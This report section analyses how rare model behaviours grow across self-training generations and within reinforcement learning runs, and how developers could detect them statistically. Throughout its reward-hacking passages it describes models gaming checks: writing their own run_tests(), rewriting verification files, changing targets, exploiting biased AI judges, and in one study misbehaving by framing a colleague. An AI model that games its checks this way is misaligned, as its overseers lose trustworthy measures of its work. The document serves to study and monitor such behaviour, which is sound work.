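The sharpest growth in any of these experiments came from a setting in the sampling software. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026; a different Liu) trained StableLM-2-1.6B on its own continuations of encyclopedia passages, restarting from the original weights each time. They measured 800 texts per generation, and the meaningless phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of them at first, then in 16, 577 and finally all 800. The first two growth factors are 8 and 36.

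The cause was the random seed, a number that determines which random numbers a program draws. To choose each token, vLLM, a program for running language models, draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If a researcher sets one seed for a whole batch, every text gets the same random numbers at the same position. A token with a very small random number is then often chosen in many of the texts. At one position, for example, the model wrote "in" in 262 of 800 texts, when about 5 would have been normal.

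If the researcher reuses the seed in the next generation, the random draws favour the same tokens again, and training has already made those tokens more probable. When Liu and Han gave each text its own seed, the phrase never appeared. After three generations, 99.9% of four-word sequences were unique, compared with 15% when the seed was reused.

A monitor would have had trouble even identifying which phrase would become most common. After one generation, "La County Public Library" was in 18.6% of texts, up from 1.3%, while the phrase that later became most common was in only 2%. The library phrase peaked at 25.9% in the next generation and then dropped to 0.8%.

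Changing the shared seed in every generation slowed the process but did not always stop it. In another model, "British Army Chief General" rose from 3.4% of texts in generation 4 to 14.5% in generation 8, an average growth factor of 1.44 per generation, which would look like a typical outbreak on a chart.

The model had learned the dominant phrase, so the growth was real and not a counting error. When Liu and Han took the model from the end of the reused-seed run and gave each text its own seed, 46% of the texts still contained the phrase. A developer who saw this trend would be right that the phrase was spreading, but would not find the cause in the reward or the content of the training examples. The cause was the reused seed, and the remedy is to use a separate seed for every text.

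Liu and Han found the same seeding pattern in a published study of model collapse by Kazdan and colleagues. In one iteration of the study's released data, three-quarters of the rows are texts that occur 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han don't claim that the pattern explains the study's findings. They suggest checking for it by counting how often responses to different prompts begin with the same three words. In five models, before any training, the share was 6% to 9% with a shared seed and at most 0.3% with separate seeds.

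### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about measurement. A score that started at 10 and grew by 8.5% per generation, as fast as Liu's discourse markers, would reach 22.6 after ten generations. Roe and colleagues would not count this as amplification because the rise is less than 15 points. Their rule also excludes any run that starts above 85. The rule suits a search for dramatic personality changes, but an early warning system would need to detect smaller ones.

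Liu and Han compared restarting training with continuing from old weights in StableLM-2-1.6B, using separate seeds, and found that the diversity and perplexity of the text were about the same. Together with the tests by Roe and colleagues, this suggests that continuing from old weights has little effect without selection.

Selection accounts for more of the differences. Roe and colleagues selected explicitly, using preference pairs. In the runs by Liu and Han, selection came from reused random numbers, and in Liu's case probably also from the sampling settings. In the main run, those settings slightly favoured likely words, excluded very unlikely ones and penalised repetition. When Liu removed the first two adjustments and sampled from the model's full probabilities for five generations, the group of features that includes discourse markers fell by about 11% on average. This fits Riis's result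 that unmodified sampling gives no word an advantage. The repetition penalty may have favoured connecting words in the main run, but Liu's comparisons did not isolate its effect.

Sampling settings could also explain why stereotypes grow while implanted quirks fade. Developers often lower a setting called *temperature*, which makes likely choices more likely. For a simple choice between two options, a temperature of 0.9, which Proskurina and colleagues used, multiplies the log-odds by 1/0.9. A model that would otherwise write "she" in 60% of nurses' biographies would then write it in 61%. After five generations, if each model copied its predecessor's outputs perfectly, the share would reach about two-thirds. A quirk with a probability of 1% would fall to 0.6% in the first generation. Real text involves many linked choices, so this example illustrates only the direction of the effect.

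### Growth towards a fixed level

A behaviour can also rise at first because the loop pulls it towards a particular level. Researchers have studied this with transmission chains, in which one model rewrites a text, another rewrites the result, and no model is trained. An early example is *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023).

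Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 starting texts. The models had to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. For every combination of model and task, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text, such as its length or toxicity, from its value in the starting text:

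final value = I + s × starting value

If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process converges to a fixed level, I/(1 − s), which they call an *attractor*. They found one in every case. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. Texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini. Attraction was stronger when the task was less constrained.

A trait that is settling towards a stable level, or attractor, can look like an outbreak at first. Suppose a trait scores 10 and each generation moves it halfway towards 50. The next scores are 30, 40 and 45, with growth factors of 3.0, 1.3 and 1.1. Someone who saw only the first step would expect rapid growth to continue. A second chain started at 90 would reveal the attractor, because its scores would fall to 70, 60 and 55. Perez and colleagues estimated attractors from the first ten steps of their chains, and the estimates agreed reasonably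 well with the texts after 50 steps. They did not train their models on those texts, so the method would need testing on a training loop.

### How far do small models speak for production pipelines?

Model size alone may have little effect on whether behaviours fade, persist or grow. Roe and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and found the same mixture as in a model with 4 billion, where some behaviours faded, some persisted and a few grew. The largest model Liu tested had 2.8 billion parameters, and most of the other models in these studies were smaller.

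The amount of data is a bigger difference. Companies train on far more than a few dozen examples, which should suppress the erratic growth that Roe and colleagues saw in small samples. The reduced noise would also make a weak but consistent push easier to see.

Most of these experiments also trained only on model-written text after the first generation. In the simple model above, fresh human text would dilute growth as slow as Liu's. If 30% of the training data came from the previous model, a factor of 1.085 would become an R of 0.3 × 1.085, or about 0.33. Discourse markers would settle at a frequency about 4% above the level from human text alone, instead of doubling.

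The experiments on plain imitation leave out the filters and rewards that companies use to select outputs, so their mostly reassuring results don't carry over to pipelines that include them. In OpenAI's account, the goblins began with a reward. The preference experiments exaggerate selection, since real users don't choose the newest model's response every time. Restarting from the original model as a defence would discard any useful improvements the company had accumulated along with the unwanted habit.

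Roe and colleagues suggest a test closer to practice, in which researchers alternate preference training with fine-tuning on a fixed, curated dataset. This would show whether regular training on unchanged text is enough to keep a trait stable. If the researchers also published the number of responses that showed the trait in each generation, others could estimate growth factors and their uncertainty, which they can't do from a judge's average score.

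## Can growth be seen within a single reinforcement learning run?

A behaviour can go from rare to common within a single reinforcement learning run. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) asked a small Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using the word "Tuesday". The share of stories containing the word rose from 0.16% to 47.7% by step 100. A developer who knows which word to count can track this growth at every step. Predicting when the word will reach half of all rollouts is harder, because the growth curve depends on the training algorithm, competing rewards and luck.

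### How reward makes a rare output common

Reinforcement learning on language models usually uses policy gradient methods, which score each rollout by how far its reward is above or below the average. The model's behaviour can change completely without the model learning anything new.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, fine-tuned a small model to answer half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the two sets differed only in their labels. The name and the refusals were not themselves rewarded, but they spread because they came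 with correct answers, much as the goblins seem to have come with playful answers.

### Three possible growth curves

The simplest case has one prompt and two possible outputs, one with the behaviour and one without. The model has a score for each output. A function called softmax makes each output's probability proportional to e raised to its score, so the difference between the two scores is the log-odds of the behaviour. Let p be the prevalence and Δ the extra reward the behaviour earns.

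1. The average reward is pΔ above the reward for the output without the behaviour. The output with the behaviour therefore beats the average by (1 − p)Δ, and the other falls short by pΔ.
2. Plain policy gradient changes each score in proportion to the output's probability times its reward relative to the average. One score rises by p(1 − p)Δ and the other falls by the same amount.
3. The log-odds therefore rise by 2p(1 − p)Δ.
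4. A small rise in the log-odds raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so p grows at a rate of 2Δ × p²(1 − p)².

Barzdukas and colleagues derive the rule in step 2 for any number of options, and *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) contains the same expression.

While the behaviour is rare, its proportional growth rate is about 2Δp, so the rate doubles whenever the prevalence doubles. The rate keeps rising until the behaviour reaches a third of outputs, whereas in an epidemic with a constant R it doesn't rise with prevalence.

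The natural gradient measures the size of an update by how much it changes the output probabilities instead of the scores. This removes the extra factor of p(1 − p), so the log-odds rise at a constant rate and the odds grow exponentially, as they did under constant selection between model generations. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that this matches the replicator equation, which describes how a type with higher fitness spreads through a population.

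Many language model experiments use a third method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of rollouts for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If only the behaviour affects the reward and the groups are large, the standard deviation is Δ × √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it boosts rare behaviours, and prevalence grows in proportion to (p(1 − p))^1.5, which lies between the other two cases.

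The invented example below starts at 1%, with the speeds set so that prevalence reaches 2% at step 51 in every column.

| Prevalence | Plain policy gradient | Large groups with GRPO | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | step 0 | step 0 | step 0 |
| 2% | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| 4% | 78 | 89 | 104 |
| 8% | 92 | 116 | 157 |
| 16% | 100 | 137 | 215 |
| 32% | 105 | 156 | 281 |
| 50% | 108 | 169 | 336 |

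An analyst who sees prevalence double in 51 steps and assumes exponential growth would expect it to reach 50% around step 290. Under plain policy gradient, it reaches 50% at step 108. Waiting for more data helps only a little. At step 78, the latest doubling has taken 26 steps, so the new forecast is about step 174, but prevalence is only 30 steps from reaching 50%.

A straight line through the log-odds predicts step 336, which is correct for the natural gradient but three times too late for plain policy gradient. Plotting 1/p works better for plain policy gradient, because 1/p falls at an almost constant rate while the behaviour is rare. Extending its fall from 100 to 50 gives about step 101. But that forecast would be 235 steps too early under the natural gradient, and one cannot tell from the first two measurements which curve applies.

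Real training fits none of these cases exactly. Each update affects many prompts, the learning rate usually changes during the run, and common optimisers also rescale the updates.

### Comparing the curves with measurements

Prime Intellect's forest experiment allows a rough check because each run rewarded a different word, and the words started at different frequencies. The last three columns below are this report's own calculations, scaled to match the 11 steps that "forgotten" took to appear in half of all stories.

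| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Measured steps to 50% | Plain policy gradient | Large groups with GRPO | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 47 | 27 | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 147 | 51 | 24 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 220 | 63 | 26 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 421 | 87 | 29 |

No curve fits every word. The natural gradient curve fits "midnight" but rises much too fast for the rarer words, and the plain policy gradient curve rises much too slowly for all of them. The starting frequencies are also uncertain. They are all consistent with counts out of 640 stories, in which case "Tuesday" appeared only once and "copper" twice. Some words also suit a forest story better than others.

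The time available for a warning can be short even when growth starts slowly. Prime Intellect reports that in separate runs that rewarded the word "silver", the word stayed rare for a long time, then rose from almost zero to about half of responses in roughly 20 steps. The variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the 50% point. This is expected, because the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses that earn the reward, and is largest when p is 50%. A peak in variance therefore comes too late to serve as an early warning.

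Competing rewards also changed the timing. The model earned a separate reward for following written instructions, and Prime Intellect varied how hard the instructions were to follow. "Silver" took between 38 and 77 steps to reach 50%. It spread fastest when the model could hardly earn the instruction reward, and slowest when the model could steadily improve at the stated task.

### Why repeated runs differ

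Reward can't reinforce a behaviour until it appears in a rollout, and when it first appears is a matter of chance. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one example 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 contains one 6.2% of the time. With 16 prompts per step, at least one example appears in 23% of steps for groups of 16 and 64% of steps for groups of 64. Two runs with identical settings can therefore start to amplify the same behaviour at quite different times.

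Early luck has lasting effects when a behaviour grows faster as it becomes more common, because a run that happens to sample a few extra examples moves to a steeper part of the curve. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that if two behaviours tie for the highest reward under plain policy gradient, the one that starts out more common keeps increasing its lead. Chance could therefore help decide which of two equally rewarded cheats becomes dominant. Under the natural gradient, the ratio between them would stay constant on average.

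*Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) models such variation for natural gradient training on a choice between two options with noisy rewards. It describes training as a steady drift towards the better option plus random movement. The drift is proportional to the learning rate, and the variance of the random movement is proportional to the square of the learning rate. A higher learning rate therefore increases the variance relative to the drift, which makes individual runs harder to predict from their average direction.

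### SimHack: forecasting a run before it starts

The largest study of this variation is *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, October 2026). It covers 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, with 33 training recipes and more than 19.3 million rollouts. A recipe here means the starting model, the order of the problems and settings such as the learning rate. The models were Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

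Most of the runs had a loophole in the scoring. The prompt said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but didn't supply the function, so the model could write its own. A program that passed the model's own tests earned full reward even if it failed the real ones. Deng and colleagues counted a rollout as hacking if it exploited this loophole or supplied tests that were clearly too weak, even if its solution was correct. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. If a run never reached that threshold, they recorded its last step as the onset.

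The initial hacking rate did not determine onset. Some models that hacked more often at the start took much longer to reach a 50% hacking rate, and the same starting model reached it at very different times under different recipes. This doesn't contradict the forest experiment, which changed only the rewarded word and kept the model and settings the same. A developer comparing different models or recipes can't assume that the initial rate predicts onset.

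SimHack, the simulator that Deng and colleagues built, replaces the language model with a table of probabilities. For each training problem, it stores the chance of a correct solution, a hack or some other failure. Each simulated step works as follows:

1. SimHack selects the problems that the recipe schedules for that step and draws outcomes for them at random from the stored probabilities.
2. It compares each outcome's reward with the others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
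3. It uses the results to shift the log-odds of correct solutions and hacks, both measured against other failures, on all the problems. A hack on one problem can thus make hacks on another more likely.

The shift in step 3 is A × (current offset) + b. The offset is how far training has moved the log-odds from their starting value. A and b depend on the outcomes just drawn and on how strongly each problem influences the others. SimHack learns the strength of these influences from real runs. It also smooths the shifts, so each outcome affects several later steps.

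The smoothing spreads out an outcome's effect with shrinking weights, much as the generation interval does in a renewal equation. But R multiplies past cases, whereas SimHack changes the log-odds, and the change persists until other outcomes reverse it. Rewarded correct solutions can also reduce hacking. SimHack has separate influences between problems, so it is closer to a next-generation matrix than to a single R.

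In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model with one recipe, then used it to predict onset for the larger model under eight recipes. SimHack needed sample rollouts from the larger model before training, but none from the target runs. Its predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the target recipe. SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85 against 0.67.

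The comparison reflects random variation as much as it reflects SimHack's accuracy. Deng and colleagues had ten real runs of each recipe and repeatedly split them into two sets of five, using one set to predict the other. The error was 23.5%, so the medians of two sets of runs of the same recipe typically differed by nearly a quarter. For one recipe, the difference was 44.5%. SimHack's median came from 100 low-compute simulations, so it had much less sampling noise. For a cautious estimate of the earliest fifth of onsets, SimHack was barely better than the five real runs.

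Both methods had zero error on one recipe, which used a lower learning rate. This is probably because most real runs and most simulated runs did not reach 50%, so the median onset was the last step for both. Without that recipe, the average errors rise to 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five runs, so SimHack is still more accurate.

Deng and colleagues then used SimHack to choose four promising problem orders from a set they had designed by hand. In real runs, onset came 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard orders. They didn't run the designs that SimHack had ranked low, so it isn't clear how much of the delay came from SimHack's selection and how much from the designs themselves. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, brought onset earlier than many alternatives. Sampling more rollouts per problem also brought it earlier.

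SimHack forecasts a run from reference runs rather than by monitoring the run itself. It needs reference runs with the same loophole and the same pool of problems, and a working detector for the hack. SimHack is therefore useful for choosing between recipes when a developer already knows about a loophole, but it can't warn of an unknown behaviour.

### A few bad examples in the fine-tuning data

A rare habit copied from another model's answers during fine-tuning could grow quickly once reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (March 2026) tested this with an arithmetic game. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target and write its answer in a program file. A second file checks the answer. The model can cheat by changing the problem or by rewriting the check so that it always passes.

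Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, as developers commonly do, kept those that passed the check. This filter couldn't remove successful cheats, which made up about 1.2% of the remaining 15,599 examples, or fewer than 200. The team fine-tuned several models on this data and then trained them with GRPO, rewarding any answer that passed the check.

Hacking started near zero and became common within about 100 steps in the susceptible models. It peaked at 80–90% during training in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning.

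The fine-tuning examples also influenced which cheat spread. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the check. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, instead changed the target to a number it could reach. A developer who counted only rewritten checks would have found no hacking in the smaller model, although about 60% of its answers were hacks.

The final rate also depends on how the developer samples the model. Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96.3% of its answers when it always chose the most likely next word, but in 85.0% with ordinary random sampling. A monitor that switched between these settings could record a jump in prevalence even if the model had not been trained any further.

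After the same fine-tuning on a small share of bad examples, hacking stayed near zero in Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% in some smaller models. In a separate test with 2,000 fine-tuning examples, Khalifa and colleagues set the share of cheats to 5%, 10% or 20%. Hacking started earlier with higher shares in all three small models they tested. In Llama-3.2-3B, it rose to about 80% at every share. In Qwen2.5-3B, it levelled off at about 19% with 5% cheats and at 45–52% with the higher shares. A forecast that assumed hacking always becomes dominant once it starts rising would have raised a false alarm for the Qwen run with 5% cheats.

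### Runs that stall, collapse or never start

In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute found a similar mixture when they tried to reproduce an Anthropic study using openly available models and tools (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). Anthropic had reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks in its own training environments then misbehaved on unrelated tests.

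When the prompt described the possible cheats but told the model not to use them, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. When the models instead learned about the cheats from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to use them in each of two runs. Neither GPT-OSS model did, so knowing about a cheat didn't guarantee that it would spread.

One Olmo run learned to hack, collapsed to almost no reward, and then learned to hack again more robustly. A monitor that treated the collapse as the end of the outbreak would have been wrong. Golechha and colleagues had no explanation for this pattern.

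The wider misbehaviour was less consistent than the cheating. In one test of whether a model would frame a colleague, models from two Olmo-7B runs that differed only in their random seed misbehaved 65% and 39% of the time. Other tests showed little change. Hacking rates therefore can't replace a direct measurement of wider harm.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to produce hacking in Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. But smaller Qwen 3 models hacked readily in the runs by Deng and colleagues, so a developer can't assume that a model family is safe because one set of loopholes produced little hacking.

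In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave an AI judge a known bias, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves, and trained Qwen3-4B against it in eight settings. Two settings produced no hacking. In the other six, hacking began between steps 68 and 478, where the start was defined as the point when both the unearned reward and the shortcut behind it had become noticeable.

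In the three runs where hacking began by step 116, the favoured feature was about equally common in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. In the three runs where hacking began later, it was more common in bad answers during those steps. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that measuring selection early could help give warning before growth is visible.

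### Has anyone tested simple growth forecasts?

No published study appears to have fitted an exponential or logistic curve to the early prevalence of a behaviour in a reinforcement learning run and then checked the predicted onset against the actual onset. The closest attempts each leave out part of that test.

EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* fitted straight lines to early measurements and used the slopes to predict which types of cheat would exceed 10%. With measurements from roughly the first dozen training steps, the best method separated all 6 types that did from the 10 cases that didn't. But the models were trained by supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, and most of the negative cases came from models that had never trained on cheats. The successful slopes also came from estimates designed for very rare events rather than plain counts of cheats.

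*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) tested how well the current hacking rate during reinforcement learning predicts the rate 20 steps later. Among checkpoints with less than 5% hacking, the average later rate ranged from 5% to 37%, depending on how well the model could already explain the loophole when asked. The current rate alone was therefore a poor predictor. However, the group below 5% could include checkpoints at both 0.1% and 4%, and the paper did not test the recent trend, which a growth forecast would also use.

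They also found that hacking can return quickly after training has suppressed it. When they switched to an accurate reward, hacking fell from 40% to 3%. After they restored the faulty reward, hacking took 22 steps to reach 25% again, compared with 164 from the start of the original run. Those 164 steps include a long period with almost no hacking, so the difference doesn't show that growth from 3% was faster the second time.

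The records behind SimHack would allow a proper test, and Deng and colleagues plan to release them. An analyst could stop each run when hacking first reached 1%, 2% or 5%, fit the competing curves to the earlier steps, and compare the predicted onset with the real one. Runs that never reached 50% should stay in the test, since leaving them out would hide false alarms. A growth forecast would be useful only if it beat a simpler one, such as the median onset of earlier runs with the same recipe.

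## How many samples and how much lead time does a warning need?

The number of cases a warning needs depends mainly on how small a rise the developer wants to catch.

### Counting enough cases

Suppose a developer samples the same number of responses from an old model and a new one. While a behaviour is rare, the uncertainty in its growth factor depends almost entirely on the two case counts:

standard error of ln(growth factor) ≈ √(1/cases before + 1/cases after)

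With 80 cases before and 120 after, the growth factor is 1.5 and the standard error of its logarithm is 0.144. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% range of 1.13 to 1.99.

These are also roughly the counts needed to detect a 1.5-fold rise by the usual standards of a 5% significance level and 80% power. Such a test raises a false alarm in 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed and catches 80% of real rises of the chosen size. To meet both standards, the logarithm of the growth factor has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84).

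| Growth factor to detect | Cases before | Cases after | Responses per model at 0.1% prevalence | Responses per model at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,650 | 1,815 | 1.65 million | 165 million |
| 1.5 | 80 | 120 | 80,000 | 8 million |
| 2 | 25 | 49 | 25,000 | 2.5 million |
| 2.75 | 11 | 29 | 11,000 | 1.1 million |

With a long enough record of earlier responses to know the old rate almost exactly, the developer needs 3.2 million responses from the new model instead of 8 million. The old rate would produce 32 cases in a sample that size, and 48 are enough for a warning. Clustering increases the number of cases needed, because three mentions of goblins in one conversation are closer to one observation than to three. If clustering makes the variance of the counts five times their mean, the developer needs five times as many cases. Sampling one response per conversation avoids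 most of this increase.

Searching millions of stored responses for a word takes little compute, but recognising flattery or cheating requires a human or AI judge. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest reduces the judging it needs. A risk score that takes little compute makes suspicious items more likely to enter the sample, and the estimate then gives those items less weight to remove the resulting bias. In production, this raised the share of violations among the labelled items 6- to 11-fold.

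The gain in precision is smaller than that because unequal weights add noise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, the share of violations in the sample rose from 0.5% to 1.9%, and the uncertainty range narrowed by 46%, about as much as it would have from labelling 3.4 times as many items. Relying too heavily on the score made the range 2.9 times wider than relying on it moderately.

Before release, a new model has no traffic to search, so the developer has to generate the responses. OpenAI's method replays past conversations and has the new model write the responses. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this method on GPT-5.4 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). For categories of behaviour whose rate in real use changed at least 1.5-fold, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately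 challenging prompts.

### When the detector makes mistakes

A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of clean responses it flags by mistake. Together they determine the prevalence a developer will measure:

measured prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − true prevalence)

Suppose a detector catches every case but has a false-positive rate of 1%. If true prevalence doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, measured prevalence goes from about 1.1% to 1.2%. The developer then needs about 180,000 responses from each model to detect that doubling, instead of 25,000.

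Solving the equation for true prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to AI judges:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For a rare behaviour, the correction requires a very precise estimate of the false-positive rate. The developer in the example would calculate a 1.5-fold rise if they assumed a rate of 0.9%, and a threefold rise if they assumed 1.05%. Checking 10,000 clean responses by hand would still leave an uncertainty of about 0.2 percentage points either way, which is twice the size of the rise. The absolute rise of 0.1 points is more reliable than the growth factor, because a constant false-positive rate largely cancels in the subtraction. But an increase in the false-positive rate from 1.0% to 1.1% would look just like the doubling.

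Current reward-hacking detectors fall well short of this precision. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six off-the-shelf language models as detectors on about 5,000 responses. The best had an AUROC of 0.962, the probability of rating a random hack as more suspicious than a random clean response. False-positive rates ranged from 2.2% to 35%. If 0.1% of responses were hacks, even a detector that caught them all with a 2.2% false-positive rate would raise about 22 false flags for each real hack. A stricter cut-off would reduce the false flags but miss more hacks. None of the six is among today's strongest models, so better detectors may be available.

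The four strongest models with complete results were also 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on long transcripts of tool use than on the other material, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. If a developer's tasks shifted towards long tool use, measured hacking could therefore fall even if the developer's model behaved the same.

A constant low sensitivity doesn't bias the growth factor, because it cancels out as under-reporting does in an epidemic. But a detector that catches one case in five needs five times as many responses to flag the same number of cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of AI agents' conversations in which the judge flagged nothing, and correctly argues that no correction can recover the true prevalence from zero flags. If the sensitivity is known, zero flags can still set an upper limit on prevalence. With no flags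 in 10,000 responses and a sensitivity of 20%, true prevalence is probably below 0.15%.

AI judges can also change without notice when their provider updates them. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of human-labelled examples. The examples never change, so any lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. With 200 such examples, the method detected a real version change in all 60 test runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another.

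### Screening thousands of behaviours

A developer who doesn't know which habit to expect has to watch many at once. If the developer tests whether two models use each of 10,000 words at different rates, at the 5% significance level, about 500 words will appear to have changed even if none has, half of them upward.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so that the chance of any false alarm in the whole screen is at most 5%. With the correction, detecting a 1.5-fold rise takes about 300 cases before and 440 after, instead of 80 and 120, so testing 10,000 words takes less than four times as many cases per word as testing one. Another option is to retest the 250 apparent rises on fresh responses from both models. Only about six should pass again by chance.

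Neither remedy helps with changes that are real but harmless. With enough data, almost every word's frequency will show a statistically significant difference between two models. Suppose the natural logarithms of ordinary words' growth factors from one release to the next have a standard deviation of 0.5. About 200 words in 10,000 would then rise at least 2.75-fold, however many responses the developer counted. Dobi and colleagues similarly find that labelling quality and shifts in topic often affect their daily figures more than sampling error does, so they check their alert thresholds against past variation.

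Splitting the data by personality or topic requires more tests but can reduce the number of responses needed. Suppose a behaviour is equally common everywhere and then triples in a personality that produces 2.5% of responses. The overall count rises by 5%, which takes about 6,400 cases to detect. Detecting the tripling within that personality takes about 14 cases, even after correcting for tests on eight personalities. The whole sample would then contain fewer than 600 cases. Li found the same effect in an experiment where quality dropped in a single topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the drop, but one that pooled all topics never did.

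### Checking again every week

Each additional check adds another chance of a false alarm. Li repeated a common test at the 5% level after every new score from a judge, and it eventually raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. In 16 of the 60 runs with a real change, the test raised an alarm before the change happened.

Statisticians have designed tests that remain valid however often someone looks. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use one based on betting. A simple version would work as follows for a behaviour with a normal prevalence of 0.1%, if the developer wants to detect a rise to 0.15%:

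1. Start with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. Multiply the stake by 1.5 for each response that shows the behaviour, and by 0.9995 for each one that doesn't.
3. Raise the alarm if the stake reaches 20.

If prevalence is still 0.1%, the gains and losses cancel on average, and the probability that the stake will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20. If prevalence has risen to 0.15%, the stake reaches 20 after about 30,000 responses on average. In Li's comparison, a test like this raised false alarms in 3% of the unchanged runs.

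In this simple version, the stake shrinks during a long quiet period, so a later rise takes longer to push it to 20. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) discusses change-point detection, a family of methods for finding a shift at an unknown time. Setting an alarm threshold for these methods also means choosing between fewer false alarms and a shorter delay.

Richter and colleagues detected changes in how toxic a model's responses were with only hundreds of prompts. Rare habits take more prompts to detect. Every response has a toxicity score that can shift a little, so each one can provide evidence of a change, but 500 responses will contain, on average, only half a case of a behaviour with a prevalence of 0.1%.

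### From growth to lead time

The log-odds of a behaviour reach zero when half of all responses show it. If its odds grow by the same factor with every release, the time left is therefore:

releases until 50% = −(current log-odds) / ln(growth factor of the odds)

A behaviour that appears in 0.1% of responses has log-odds of −6.91. If its odds grow 2.75-fold with each release, its log-odds rise by 1.01 per release, and it reaches half of all responses after about seven releases (6.91/1.01).

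| Growth factor of the odds per release | From 1 in 100,000 | From 0.1% | From 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 28 releases | 17 | 11 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| 2.75 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Larger samples extend the lead time only slowly. With ten times as many responses, a developer can detect the same growth at a tenth of the prevalence. If prevalence grows 2.75-fold per release, the warning comes ln(10)/ln(2.75), or 2.3, releases earlier.

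A sample large enough to detect growth may be far too small to forecast it. With 80 cases in one release and 120 in the next, the growth factor could be from 1.13 to 1.99, so a behaviour now at 0.1% could take from 10 to 56 releases to reach 50%. Growth can also speed up, as it does within some reinforcement learning runs, or level off if fresh human text dilutes the behaviour.

### What the goblin figures can support

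OpenAI reported that use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but it did not publish the counts, the number of responses it searched or the absolute prevalence. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate an uncertainty range for either rise, but they can work out how many mentions each would need to be statistically significant.

If mentions of "goblin" rose from 4 to 11, the 95% range for the growth factor would be 0.9 to 8.6, which is consistent with no growth. A rise from 8 to 22 would be significant at the 5% level. The rise in "gremlin" was smaller, so it would need about 36 mentions before and 55 after to be significant. If OpenAI had found the words by screening 10,000 words with a Bonferroni correction, "goblin" would need about 28 mentions before and 76 after, and "gremlin" about 200 before and 300 after.

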